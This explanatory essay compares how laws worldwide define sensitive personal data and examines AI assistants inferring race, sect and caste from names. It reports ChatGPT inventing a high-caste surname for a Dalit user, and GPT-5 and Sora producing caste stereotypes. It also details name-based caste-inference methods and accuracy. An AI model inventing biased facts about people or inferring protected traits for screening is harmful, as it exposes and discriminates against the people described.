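# Whose definition of sensitive information should a globally deployed AI assistant follow?

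## What makes information sensitive, and where an assistant handles it

Sensitive information is personal information that a law, a community or a developer's rule protects more strongly than other personal information. Health, religion, ethnic origin and identity numbers are common examples, but countries disagree on the list. One state records beside every voter's name a fact that another state forbids employers to ask for. AI assistants, the chatbots and software agents that companies build on large language models, serve people in many of these countries. Their developers must therefore decide which personal facts an assistant will reveal, guess, remember or withhold, and for whom.

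If a user pastes in two hundred names and asks which community each person belongs to, current models can often answer. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the race of 83.8% of Florida voters from a full name and a location, compared with 78.0% for the usual statistical method. The same model sorted Lebanese voters into seven religious sects with 66.5% accuracy overall. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, who mostly don't. Dasanaike also had models infer caste in India and tribe in Uganda.

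In the United States the request has a respectable history. Researchers who want to measure racial gaps often find that the records leave race out, because of legal restrictions or because asking feels intrusive. As Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, explain, the standard remedy is to estimate race from surname and place of residence. For each racial group the method computes

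P(race | place, surname) ∝ P(race | place) × P(race | surname) / P(race)

and then scales the results so that they add up to one. Take the surname Garcia. In the 2020 Census 91% of the people who bore it chose Hispanic, according to DRG News (2026), and Hispanic people were 18.7% of the population. If half of a Garcia's neighbors are Hispanic, the formula gives about a 98% chance that this Garcia is too. If one neighbor in twenty is Hispanic, the chance drops to about 70% (lumping everyone else into a single group). The census tables behind such sums cover roughly 156,600 surnames, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) carries a note that the data identify no individual. That is true of the tables. Once somebody runs them against a list of named people, though, the output is a guess about each person on it.

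Health researchers use the method to track disparities in care, political scientists use it to study turnout, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted it to catch discriminatory lenders. But Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the Bureau was giving up its statistical analysis of unintended bias under the main US law on equal access to credit.

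The user might instead be a personnel manager in Lyon who also wants to measure discrimination. CNIL's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), the French data-protection regulator's guidance on workplace diversity surveys, rests on a 2007 decision of France's Constitutional Council. Under that decision, such surveys may not collect anyone's real or supposed ethno-racial group. The manager may ask employees where they were born, what nationality they held at birth, and how they think other people see them, but she may not ask their race or offer a list of ethnic groups. The guidance covers questionnaires that employees fill in themselves, so it does not mention software that guesses ethnicity. Still, a group guessed from a surname very probably counts as a "supposed" one, and the employee gets no chance to tick "I do not wish to answer".

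Lebanon's voter file already records each voter's sect, so an election official who asked an assistant to sort names by sect would learn nothing new, but an employer who asked for the same thing might learn a lot.

### Lists of categories and flows of information

The French rule and the American practice both start from a category, race. Most privacy law also starts from categories. The special categories in Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Lists are appealing because a clerk or a program can check a form against them without knowing anything about the people involved.

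Names appear on no such list, yet a model can infer a person's sect from a name. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) respond to scholars who conclude from this that if AI can infer everything from everything, categories protect nobody and regulators may as well drop them. They think the premise is exaggerated. Developers often force a complicated human trait to fit data that barely represent it, then claim that the machine has discovered the trait. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this forced fit conceptual overfitting. The Lebanese result for Greek Catholics partly supports them, since a model cannot tell a person's sect from a name that several sects share. But they concede that AI inference weakens any rule based on data categories alone, and they propose keeping the type of information as one consideration among several.

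Those other considerations come from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, people keep their privacy when information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, even if it doesn't stay secret. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a fuller statement of the theory. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income loses no privacy, because landlords ordinarily see such things, but a person loses some when a good friend passes on the details of their troubled marriage.

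To judge a movement of information, Nissenbaum requires five facts about it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) includes an everyday case, a coworker who knows about a colleague's illness and gets a question about it:

| Parameter | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Sender | A coworker |
| Recipient | A consulting specialist |
| Person described | Jordan |
| Type of information | A chronic health condition |
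| Terms of transmission | Jordan has given explicit permission |

The researchers then keep four rows fixed and replace the specialist with a family member, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. On a bare list, all five versions fall under "health". Few people would react the same way to all five, even if Jordan's permission didn't change.

The last row, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, is the least familiar. It is the condition under which information moves, such as with consent, in confidence, for money, or because a statute requires it. She uses security cameras to show how much this condition matters. A camera changes the terms because the people it records cannot see the operator, whereas they could see a passer-by watching them. The type of information stays the same, since, as defenders of cameras point out, any passer-by could see the same people in the same street.

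Nissenbaum accepts that norms vary over time and between cultures, that some are known only locally, and that many of her examples come from contemporary life in the United States. Answering the questions her theory raises therefore requires local knowledge. When a new practice breaks an old norm, she initially favors the norm, then compares whose interests each serves and how well each supports the purposes of the setting and values such as fairness and autonomy. Medical confidentiality supports the purposes of medicine because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away. The same reasoning can justify disclosing a patient's information when public health officials need to trace an infection.

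Critics doubt that this procedure yields a definite answer. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that in court its complexity would favor whichever side could afford the more elaborate argument, usually a corporation. He also cites earlier work contending that an analysis built on prevailing norms misses the concerns of vulnerable groups. Nissenbaum herself recognizes that a norm may be entrenched only because the powerful like it, and she hopes the evaluation will expose such cases. Both problems seem worse for an assistant than in court. A settled local habit of asking about caste or sect may be quite unfair to the people who have to answer, and a developer that interprets norms for its own product is deciding a question in which it has an interest.

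### Statutes and surveys as substitutes for norms

Researchers who test language models have eagerly adopted contextual integrity, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that they mostly misapply it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reduce the theory to four tenets: privacy is appropriate flow; appropriate flows follow privacy norms; five parameters describe a flow; and the norms must pass an ethical evaluation. They then check nine research works on chatbots and agents against these tenets. Seven use all five parameters, but only one treats privacy as appropriate flow. The rest measure something else, such as leaks of "private" data. None satisfies either the tenet on privacy norms or the one on ethical evaluation.

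The failure on the second tenet matters most here. Some of the works take a statute as the norm, often HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and score a model on whether it complies. Others score the model against survey respondents' views of what is acceptable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to the first approach because taking a stranger's picture on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. They object to the second because patients may well find it inappropriate that US doctors must report certain diseases, yet the reporting serves the purposes of medicine.

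There is also evidence that what people want can differ from what they think the norm is. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how much room people gave to personal preference in their own behavior with how much they thought was socially appropriate. Respondents in the United States and South Africa gave preference less room than they thought the norm allowed, while British respondents gave it slightly more. People also agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country, which makes it hard to identify a single local norm by polling residents.

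Shvartzshnaider and Duddu instead propose that academics, governments and industry deliberate over which norms should stand. That is a reasonable way to write a policy, but it doesn't help an assistant that has a few seconds to answer. Developers will presumably keep using statutes and surveys as substitutes, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not object as long as nobody presents the result as privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. A high score on a test based on these substitutes means that the model agrees with a particular law or sample of people. Even that interpretation requires caution, because none of the nine works checked whether rewording the question or reordering the options changed the model's answer.

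### Where an assistant applies a definition

An assistant applies some definition of sensitive information, whether or not anyone chose it, when it answers questions about people, draws inferences, remembers information, uses tools, filters text, or refuses requests.

The plainest case is when a user asks about a named person. By answering, the assistant becomes the sender of the information, and it can rarely confirm the recipient's role. Often the question arises indirectly, because users tell assistants about other people, such as their mothers, tenants and exes. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) observes that the user of a chatbot is usually both the sender and the person described, but that anyone else the user writes about is also a person described.

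Inference can reveal information that nobody disclosed. Nissenbaum retells an old story in which a priest at a party remarks that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later, a guest greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer, though neither remark is enough on its own. A language model reads far more remarks than a party guest hears, and to draw inferences from the pasted list of names, it needs only general knowledge of which groups of people tend to have which names.

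An assistant with memory can use a fact outside the conversation in which the user shared it. Someone who mentions a brother's diagnosis while asking how to support him has not obviously agreed to have it appear months later in a draft of the family newsletter.

An assistant with tools can send information to outsiders. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a restaurant that requires a phone number to confirm a table. Most people would share it, but a particular user may not want to, and that preference can't be inferred from a general norm. Their system compares each request with the user's earlier decisions. If the user once let a bank have a full Social Security number to open an account, the system infers permission to give the same bank part of the number for the same purpose. If the earlier decisions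 don't settle a request, the system asks the user. It cut the error on requests the user would approve by up to 40.6% compared with a model that simply read the same past decisions. The method works well for the user's own data but gives no guidance about a colleague's, because the colleague's decisions are not in the user's history.

A personal-data filter, software that finds personal information in text so that it can be masked, often runs before the model reads anything. The filter's developers have then already decided what counts as sensitive, perhaps for a different country, and the model cannot recover the masked information.

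Refusing can look like the way to avoid all this. It is a decision like the others, and it can be the wrong one.

### Two kinds of error and four parties

Over-protection means withholding or avoiding information that the people concerned would want used. Under-protection means revealing, inferring or using information that they would want guarded. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) illustrates both with a customer's home address. If a delivery team asks where to bring the customer's purchase, withholding the address is over-protection because the purchase can't be delivered. If a fellow shopper asks for the address during a chat about laptops, giving it out is under-protection.

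Two harder cases fall between these. In one, the curious shopper works for a courier firm but is not arranging a delivery. In the other, the purchase is real, but the person asking works in the retailer's marketing department. The assistant should withhold the address in both. No rule that treats all addresses alike can handle all four cases, because always withholding fails the delivery case and always sharing fails the other three.

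However, "the people concerned" may want different things, and some of them are absent. Four parties have a stake in a typical exchange. The user types the request. The data subject, as the law calls them, is the person the information is about. A business may have deployed the assistant in its own product with its own instructions. The developer trained the model and set its general rules. European law assigns duties according to who decides what. Under the CNIL guidance, the organization that sets the purpose and main features of the processing is the controller, one that acts on the controller's instructions is a processor, and two that decide together share responsibility. Which label fits a developer or a deploying business depends on the arrangement between them.

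The user, the people described, the company deploying the assistant and the model's developer can all be in different countries. A recruiter in Paris might paste in the names of applicants from Beirut, using hiring software from a company in Singapore that runs on a model from California. In France, an employer's diversity survey is not allowed to record even a supposed ethnic group. Lebanon's voter file lists voters' sects, and the US Census Bureau publishes data on surnames by race. The assistant is following instructions written by the company in Singapore. The applicants chose none of this and may never learn that the recruiter asked an assistant about them.

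## How data protection laws define sensitive information

Most data protection laws set basic duties for all personal information and stricter ones for some of it. The information under stricter duties has many names, such as special categories in the EU, specific personal data in Indonesia, and information that needs "special care" in Japan. In the table, "yes" means the provision names the fact and "no" means it doesn't. Quotation marks show the law's own words, translated where necessary, when they don't quite match the column heading.

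| Law | Caste | Religion | Ethnic or tribal origin | Identity number | Health | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Art. 9 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | no tier | no tier | no tier | no tier | no tier | no tier |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 28 | no | yes | no | no | yes | "financial accounts" |
| Japan: Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Art. 2 | "social status" | "creed" | "race" | no | "medical history" | no |
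| Indonesia: Law 27 of 2022, Art. 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Turkey: Law 6698, Art. 6 | no | yes, with sect | yes | no | yes | no |
| Saudi Arabia: Personal Data Protection Law, Art. 1 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kenya: Data Protection Act 2019, s. 2 | no | "belief" | "ethnic social origin" | no | yes | "property details" |
| South Africa: Protection of Personal Information Act, s. 26 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
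| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Art. 5 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act, s. 1798.140 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | account details with an access code |

Every law with a stricter tier for sensitive data includes health data in it. Nearly all include religion too, but Indonesia's law classes it as general data, along with full name and marital status. Only California's law includes identity numbers in the stricter tier. Other places regulate them separately. Article 87 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex, 2016) lets each EU member state set conditions for processing them, and Japan has a dedicated statute for its national identity number.

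None of the eleven laws names caste, not even India's. Japan's comes closest with "social status", which the regulator's guidelines explain as a standing that a person cannot easily escape by their own efforts.

Some countries' definitions include categories that are not on the European list. Kenya's includes the names of a person's children, parents and spouse, so a company whose assistant helps someone in Nairobi address Christmas cards to family is handling sensitive data. Turkey's includes how people dress. Saudi Arabia's includes the fact that one or both of a person's parents are unknown. The original 2021 Saudi law also named tribal origin and credit data, but in the official English translation of the amended law, the definition refers to "racial or ethnic origin" and omits credit data.

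Many developers and researchers probably know only the European list. *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (Sharma, Myers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 recent technical papers on privacy. Fourteen covered only the GDPR, and all but one of the 21 covered only European and North American law. Tools built on such research will tend not to treat a bank statement as sensitive. It is also easy to make mistakes when comparing the laws, and the review's own summary accidentally leaves health out of the EU's list.

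Information classified as sensitive doesn't get the same protection everywhere. A company in the EU may not process information about someone's religion unless an exception applies. In California, it may generally use the information until the consumer tells it to stop. Sharma and colleagues note that California relies on opting out, while the other five laws they compare mostly require people to opt in.

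### Three ways to write the definition

European law uses a closed list. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bans the processing of everything on the list, with exceptions that start with explicit consent. A company can't decide that religion is harmless in its work, and a regulator can't add a category that the legislature left out. Much of the list goes back to a 1981 Council of Europe convention, and Turkey, South Africa and Brazil have followed the list quite closely. This probably explains why so many countries' lists omit caste. Anyone seeking to bring caste under Article 9 would have to argue that it reveals religion or ethnic origin.

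Under Article 28 of China's law, personal information is sensitive if leaking it or using it illegally could easily injure a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. The article's examples are biometric data, religious belief, "specific identity", medical health, financial accounts, whereabouts and any personal information about children under 14. Because these are only examples, a category marked "no" in the Chinese row of the table can still be sensitive. Caste or ethnic origin, for instance, would qualify wherever exposure was likely to bring such harm. The drawback is that a company has to predict the harm before it knows which duties apply, and it may choose the prediction that makes compliance cheapest.

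India's 2023 Act has no stricter tier for sensitive data. A person's caste, HIV status and shoe size all get the same protection, although that protection is fairly demanding, since consent must be specific, informed and unambiguous. The Act mentions the sensitivity of data only as one of the factors the government weighs when deciding which companies should carry extra duties, and it doesn't define the word.

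### How caste entered India's drafts and left again

India has a list of sensitive information for now, in rules issued in 2011 under its Information Technology Act. The list covers passwords, financial information such as card details, health conditions, medical records, sexual orientation and biometric data. It omits religion and caste, and the rules exempt anything freely available to the public.

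In 2018 a committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, drafted a general privacy law. The draft kept the categories from 2011 and added official identifiers, sex life, genetic data, transgender status, intersex status, religious or political belief, and "caste or tribe". It would also have let a new data protection authority add more. The bill that the government brought to Parliament in 2019 dropped passwords but kept caste or tribe, and gave the government the power to add categories. It also counted inferences drawn for profiling as personal data, and its definition of sensitive data included anything that might "reveal" a listed fact. A file of surnames sorted by caste would therefore very likely have been sensitive under the bill, even if nobody in it had ever stated their caste.

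The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, after a parliamentary committee proposed 81 amendments. Its replacement had no list, and neither does the Act that Parliament passed a year later. The Act is less clear than the 2019 bill about whether it covers guesses. It defines personal data as "any data" about an identifiable individual, and Sharma and colleagues ask whether this includes attributes an AI system infers. A plain reading suggests it does, since a guess about someone is still data about them.

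The Act takes effect in stages, as India Code's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) allows. The government issued the detailed rules on 13 November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. The section that sets out which processing the Act covers takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Section 3. Application of Act*. The 2011 rules remain in place for now. The Act will replace them and the section of the older statute that they are based on, according to DataGuidance's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*.

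The change strengthens protection for some kinds of information and weakens it for others. Medical records and card details will lose their special status. Caste never had that status, and the older statute's duty to compensate people for careless security applied only to sensitive data. An Indian company that mishandles a list of its employees' castes will therefore owe them more under the new law, which has no sensitive tier, than it did under the older one.

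### Whose law reaches a foreign assistant

The GDPR can apply to a developer in California, whatever the citizenship of the people whose data it processes. Under Article 3, the law covers processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the people described are. It also covers a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors what they do there.

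India's Act applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in India, as Nishith Desai Associates' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023* explains. The 2022 draft would also have covered foreign companies that only profiled people in India. The final version omits that clause, so a firm that collects information about Indians from the web and sells them nothing may well fall outside the Act.

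Other countries' laws apply more broadly. Saudi law covers anyone abroad who processes data about people living in Saudi Arabia. Indonesia's law covers acts abroad that have legal consequences in Indonesia, or for Indonesian citizens elsewhere.

Suppose an agency in Berlin recruits nurses in Jakarta and uses an assistant to collect their applications. One nurse uploads a CV that states her religion and a bank statement to show that she can pay for the move. EU law applies because the agency is established in Berlin. Indonesian law very probably applies too, because the agency is dealing with an applicant in Indonesia and the consequences occur there. The GDPR puts her religion in the stricter tier but not her bank statement, while Indonesian law does the reverse. Both laws would put a vaccination record in the stricter tier if she added one.

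So a developer can't simply follow the stricter law, because neither law is stricter on every point. The agency could give the stronger protection to everything that either law lists. That works for storing documents, but it works less well if the nurse asks whether her savings are enough for a deposit in Berlin and the assistant avoids her bank statement.

The laws place these duties on the agency and its suppliers, not on the nurse or the model, which has no legal standing. Most of these laws also exempt private individuals acting for household purposes. A man who tells an assistant about his sister's depression therefore generally breaks no data protection law, but the company that stores the conversation still has duties.

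Data protection laws give almost no guidance on how the assistant should respond. If a manager at the agency asks whether the nurse is Muslim, the GDPR governs whether the agency may use that information, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should answer, refuse, or ask why the manager wants to know. These laws barely apply to a general question about which surnames are common among Javanese Christians, because it involves no identifiable person. They also tend to protect information less once it is public. India's Act excludes personal data that people have published about themselves, and the EU has an exception for facts that people have "manifestly" made public about themselves. South Africa's law doesn't protect the dead. The drafters of these statutes were thinking mostly of databases, though regulators have since addressed some of the omissions through orders to particular AI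 companies.

### When a guess counts as sensitive

Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or religious belief, and a fact can reveal something without stating it. Case C-184/20 at the EU's Court of Justice concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each official's spouse or partner. Readers can usually infer an official's sexual orientation from that name. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special categories, because the reader can deduce the protected fact.

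Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta, which linked its users' Facebook accounts to records of the other websites and apps they had visited. Some of those sites relate to a listed category, such as a dating site for gay men or the page of a political party. The Court held that collecting the visits and linking them to an account can count as processing special categories of data. It added that the ban applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In October 2024, in a case about medicines sold online (C-21/23), the Court treated customers' orders as health data even though the medicine might be for somebody else.

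Under these rulings, if a company in Paris used a model to guess its job applicants' sects from their names, as Dasanaike did with Lebanese voters, both right and wrong guesses would be special-category data. The company couldn't argue that the guesses were too unreliable to count.

It remains unclear how the rulings apply to a company that holds the names but infers nothing from them. Read literally, the rulings could make any customer list sensitive, since surnames often hint at ethnic origin. The Court has not gone that far, and a rule that did would make ordinary commerce nearly impossible. But the Court refuses to consider the company's purpose, which would be the most obvious way to limit the rule.

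Laws outside the EU set different rules for information that only suggests a sensitive fact. The Japanese regulator's guidelines exclude such information from the protected category, giving the purchase of a book about religion as an example. Brazil's law extends its stricter rules to processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person. California counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and its right to limit the use of sensitive information covers only businesses that use it to infer characteristics about the consumer. If a bookshop's recommendation software inferred from a customer's purchases that she was probably a Buddhist, it might therefore be handling special-category data in France, while in Japan the purchases alone would not count as sensitive.

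### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Meta ruling poses a worse problem for anyone who trains a language model. The Court said that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole batch if it contains even one sensitive item. A training set copied from much of the web contains millions of sensitive items.

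The European Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. A draft leaked that month would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly" reveal a protected fact, which would have undone the Lithuanian ruling, but the published proposal dropped this change. A comparison of the old and new texts by the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026), shows that the proposal keeps the list of special categories and adds new exceptions, including one for AI. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the AI exception as permission to use leftover sensitive data when removing it would take disproportionate effort.

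Member states have since narrowed that exception. In April, the presidency of the Council, where the governments negotiate, proposed to limit it to "incidental and residual" processing. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that this covers cases where a company processes sensitive data without setting out to. Another draft, reported in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, kept data collected through prompts outside the exception. That would matter a great deal for an assistant, because users describe their illnesses and their relatives in prompts.

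The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that finds any must delete it. If it technically can't, it must keep the system from outputting the data and keep the data away from third parties. Of these texts' provisions, this duty comes closest to regulating a model's outputs. If a model had learned a private person's diagnosis from an old web page and the company couldn't delete it, the company would have to prevent the model from repeating it, even to a user in a country where the diagnosis was no secret.

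A separate article in the Council's text would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without consent. The April draft had removed a similar article as unnecessary. Max Schrems's campaign group, noyb, objects in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' profits would now typically outweigh people's rights, including those of people who had never been their customers. Cornelißen reads the article more mildly, arguing that companies would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people the data describes, because the existing legal ground requires it. They disagree over whether that weighing would be real or a formality, and a court will probably have to settle it.

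None of this is law yet. Final negotiations can begin only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which EU data protection authorities had also opposed (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In November a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers not to trade citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, 2026, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*).

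A related law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has already been in force since July. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law permits the use of special categories of personal data to detect bias in AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that during the negotiations the Council wanted to allow this only where strictly necessary. A company may now have a legal basis for using ethnic origin to test whether its hiring software discriminates, but the French rule on diversity surveys prevents it from asking employees about their ethnic origin to find out whether its managers discriminate.

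### Solove's objection to lists, and the case for keeping them

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that lists of sensitive categories are arbitrary and unworkable. No coherent theory, he says, explains why the lists include trade-union membership but omit many equally dangerous facts. He thinks they are unworkable because machine learning can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data. If the law counts that ordinary data as sensitive too, the category covers nearly all data, and most organizations are already breaking the law. If the law doesn't count it, a company can avoid the rules by collecting surnames and shopping records and using software to infer the sensitive facts.

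Solove proposes regulating use, harm and risk instead. Almost no list of sensitive data includes home addresses, yet a woman could be killed if her violent ex-husband obtains hers. A caterer who uses a guest's religious affiliation to order the right meals does no harm, even though most lists include religion. Solove therefore argues that the law should consider what somebody is going to do with the information and how much harm could result.

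This is hard to fault as a description of harm, and it fits the examples of the customer's address better than any list could, but it is difficult to apply. An assistant seldom knows what a user will do with an answer, and users with bad intentions don't usually announce them. The company making the judgment also profits from a permissive one, and Diamantis makes a similar complaint about contextual integrity. With a list, a rejected applicant in Paris can show that the company recorded her religion, whereas under a pure harm standard she would have to show what the company did with that information, or was likely to do, using evidence that the company holds.

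Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps to a list. An auditor can test whether an assistant volunteers people's religions, and repeat the test next month. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether it "caused an undue risk of harm". Engelmann and Nissenbaum's doubts about how much AI can infer also weaken Solove's case. Software can still do harm by guessing badly, which is a reason to protect people from wrong guesses as well as right ones.

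Paul Ohm, another American legal scholar, defended sensitive categories in *Sensitive Information* (2015). He found that lawmakers consider the likelihood of harm and the presence of a confidential relationship, but also tend to protect information when the risk worries the majority. If so, their lists will give the weakest protection to the people who most need it. Caste fits this pattern, since the people whom exposure hurts most are a minority in India and a tiny one almost everywhere else.

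Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri proposed a compromise in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021). They would keep the existing categories of sensitive data but classify data mainly by whether a company intends to use it to learn something in those categories. They would also consider the context, in case a company falsely denies that intention. For example, a list of two hundred employees would be ordinary data when a payroll clerk sorts it by surname. If a recruiter pasted the same names into an assistant and asked for each person's religion, they would be sensitive data even before the assistant answered.

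## Caste in India: what a surname tells an assistant

While applying for postdoctoral fellowships in Bengaluru in March 2025, the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English in an application. ChatGPT improved the English but also added the surname Sharma, which signals a privileged, high-caste family, while Singha signals a Dalit one. Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, published in MIT Technology Review that October, reports that Singha hadn't given his last name in the application. ChatGPT apparently inferred Sharma from the "s" in his email address.

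Caste is a hereditary ranking of families in South Asia, and families maintain it largely by marrying within their own group. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the traditional order, with Brahmins (priests and teachers) at the top, followed by Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (merchants) and Shudras (laborers). Below and outside these four were the Dalits, whom other Indians treated as "untouchable", and the Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples. Each broad group contains many smaller castes, and a surname usually points to one of them.

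The Indian state has its own categories, which it uses to reserve seats in parliament, government jobs and college places. Most Dalit communities are on its list of Scheduled Castes (SC), and most Adivasi communities are on its list of Scheduled Tribes (ST). Other Backward Classes (OBC) covers many castes that are disadvantaged but not Dalit, and everyone else is "general".

An Indian who asks a new acquaintance's surname may well be asking about caste. *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (The India Forum, 2026) describes a 2007 study in which Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent identical job applications to more than 500 Indian companies, changing only the surname. Applicants with Dalit names got callbacks at about two thirds the rate of those with high-caste names. If fellowship committees behave like those companies, the wrong name might have helped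 Singha, though the application would have been under someone else's name.

Nobody had asked ChatGPT about caste. The India Forum's explanation is that Sharma appears far more often than Singha in faculty lists and author bylines, so a model trained on such text is more likely to produce it as an academic's name. That is plausible. If it's right, the model didn't need to infer Singha's caste, so a rule against inferring caste wouldn't have helped, though a rule against inventing facts about the user would have.

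Christopher also tested OpenAI's models directly. GPT-5 had to complete 105 sentences about Indian society with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", and it chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them. For example, it chose "Brahmin" for the clever man and "Dalit" for the sewage cleaner. An older model, GPT-4o, more often declined to choose. When prompted with "a Dalit job", OpenAI's video generator, Sora, showed dark-skinned men holding brooms or standing in manholes. Some of its pictures of "a Dalit behavior" showed animals, including a dalmatian. OpenAI did not answer questions about these findings and pointed to its existing publications on how it trains and evaluates Sora.

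### Guessing caste from a name

Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), the January version of the study that used the Florida and Lebanese voter files, includes three tests on Indian names. These give some indication of how often an assistant would be right if an employer asked it directly for people's castes. A typical prompt supplies a name and location, lists the allowed categories, and tells the model to "classify the race/ethnicity of this person based on their name and location" by choosing one. The model gets no examples and no training on local names. Dasanaike tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and three models from Chinese developers that anyone can download (DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.7-Flash).

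The first Indian test used members of parliament. Some seats are reserved for candidates from a Scheduled Caste (SC) and others for candidates from a Scheduled Tribe (ST), so the seat proves the category. Of the 130 members who won such seats in 2024, 83 were SC and 47 were ST. Gemini classified 129 correctly from their names alone. GPT-4o got 91.5% right and DeepSeek 65.4%, which is hardly better than labeling every name SC (63.8%). But many web pages list who holds each reserved seat, so Gemini may have memorized some answers instead of inferring them from the names.

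The other two tests covered people with much less written about them online. One used land records from the northern state of Bihar, which list the owner's caste, and the other used elected village heads in Rajasthan, whose official categories are recorded. Each sample had 300 people, 75 from each of the four categories, so a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. Gemini was right for 74.0% of the Bihar names and 57.0% of the Rajasthan names. The table converts Gemini's scores into the number of people it would mislabel per 1,000.

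| Actual category | Bihar: correct | Bihar: wrong per 1,000 | Rajasthan: correct | Rajasthan: wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Caste | 97.3% | 27 | 48.0% | 520 |
| Scheduled Tribe | 58.7% | 413 | 72.0% | 280 |
| Other Backward Class | 60.0% | 400 | 57.3% | 427 |
| General | 80.0% | 200 | 50.7% | 493 |
| All four, in equal numbers | 74.0% | 260 | 57.0% | 430 |

Each category's score is based on only 75 people, so any of them could easily be off by ten points. No real group of applicants contains the four categories in equal numbers. Suppose 1,000 applicants in Bihar include 600 OBC, 200 SC, 180 general and 20 ST, which is fairly close to the state's mix. At these rates Gemini would mislabel about 290 of them, including 240 OBC applicants, but it would miss only about five of the 200 SC applicants. An employer who wanted to avoid hiring Dalits would therefore find the labels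 quite useful in Bihar, even though more than a quarter of them were wrong.

Local naming customs explain most of the gap between the two states. Many Dalits in Bihar have surnames such as Paswan, Chamar or Dusadh, which any local would recognize as belonging to particular castes. Names in Rajasthan have fewer consistent caste markers. Scheduled Tribes are an exception. Gemini identified them better in Rajasthan than in Bihar, perhaps because many members of Rajasthan's largest tribe, the Meena, use the tribe's name as their surname.

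*Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), an economics paper that matches Indian politicians to castes, notes that people in some states use hereditary surnames while others use the name of a village, a father or a clan, and that these names appear in different positions within the full name. The paper uses a language model just to find the part that counts as a surname, then looks that part up in a database of communities.

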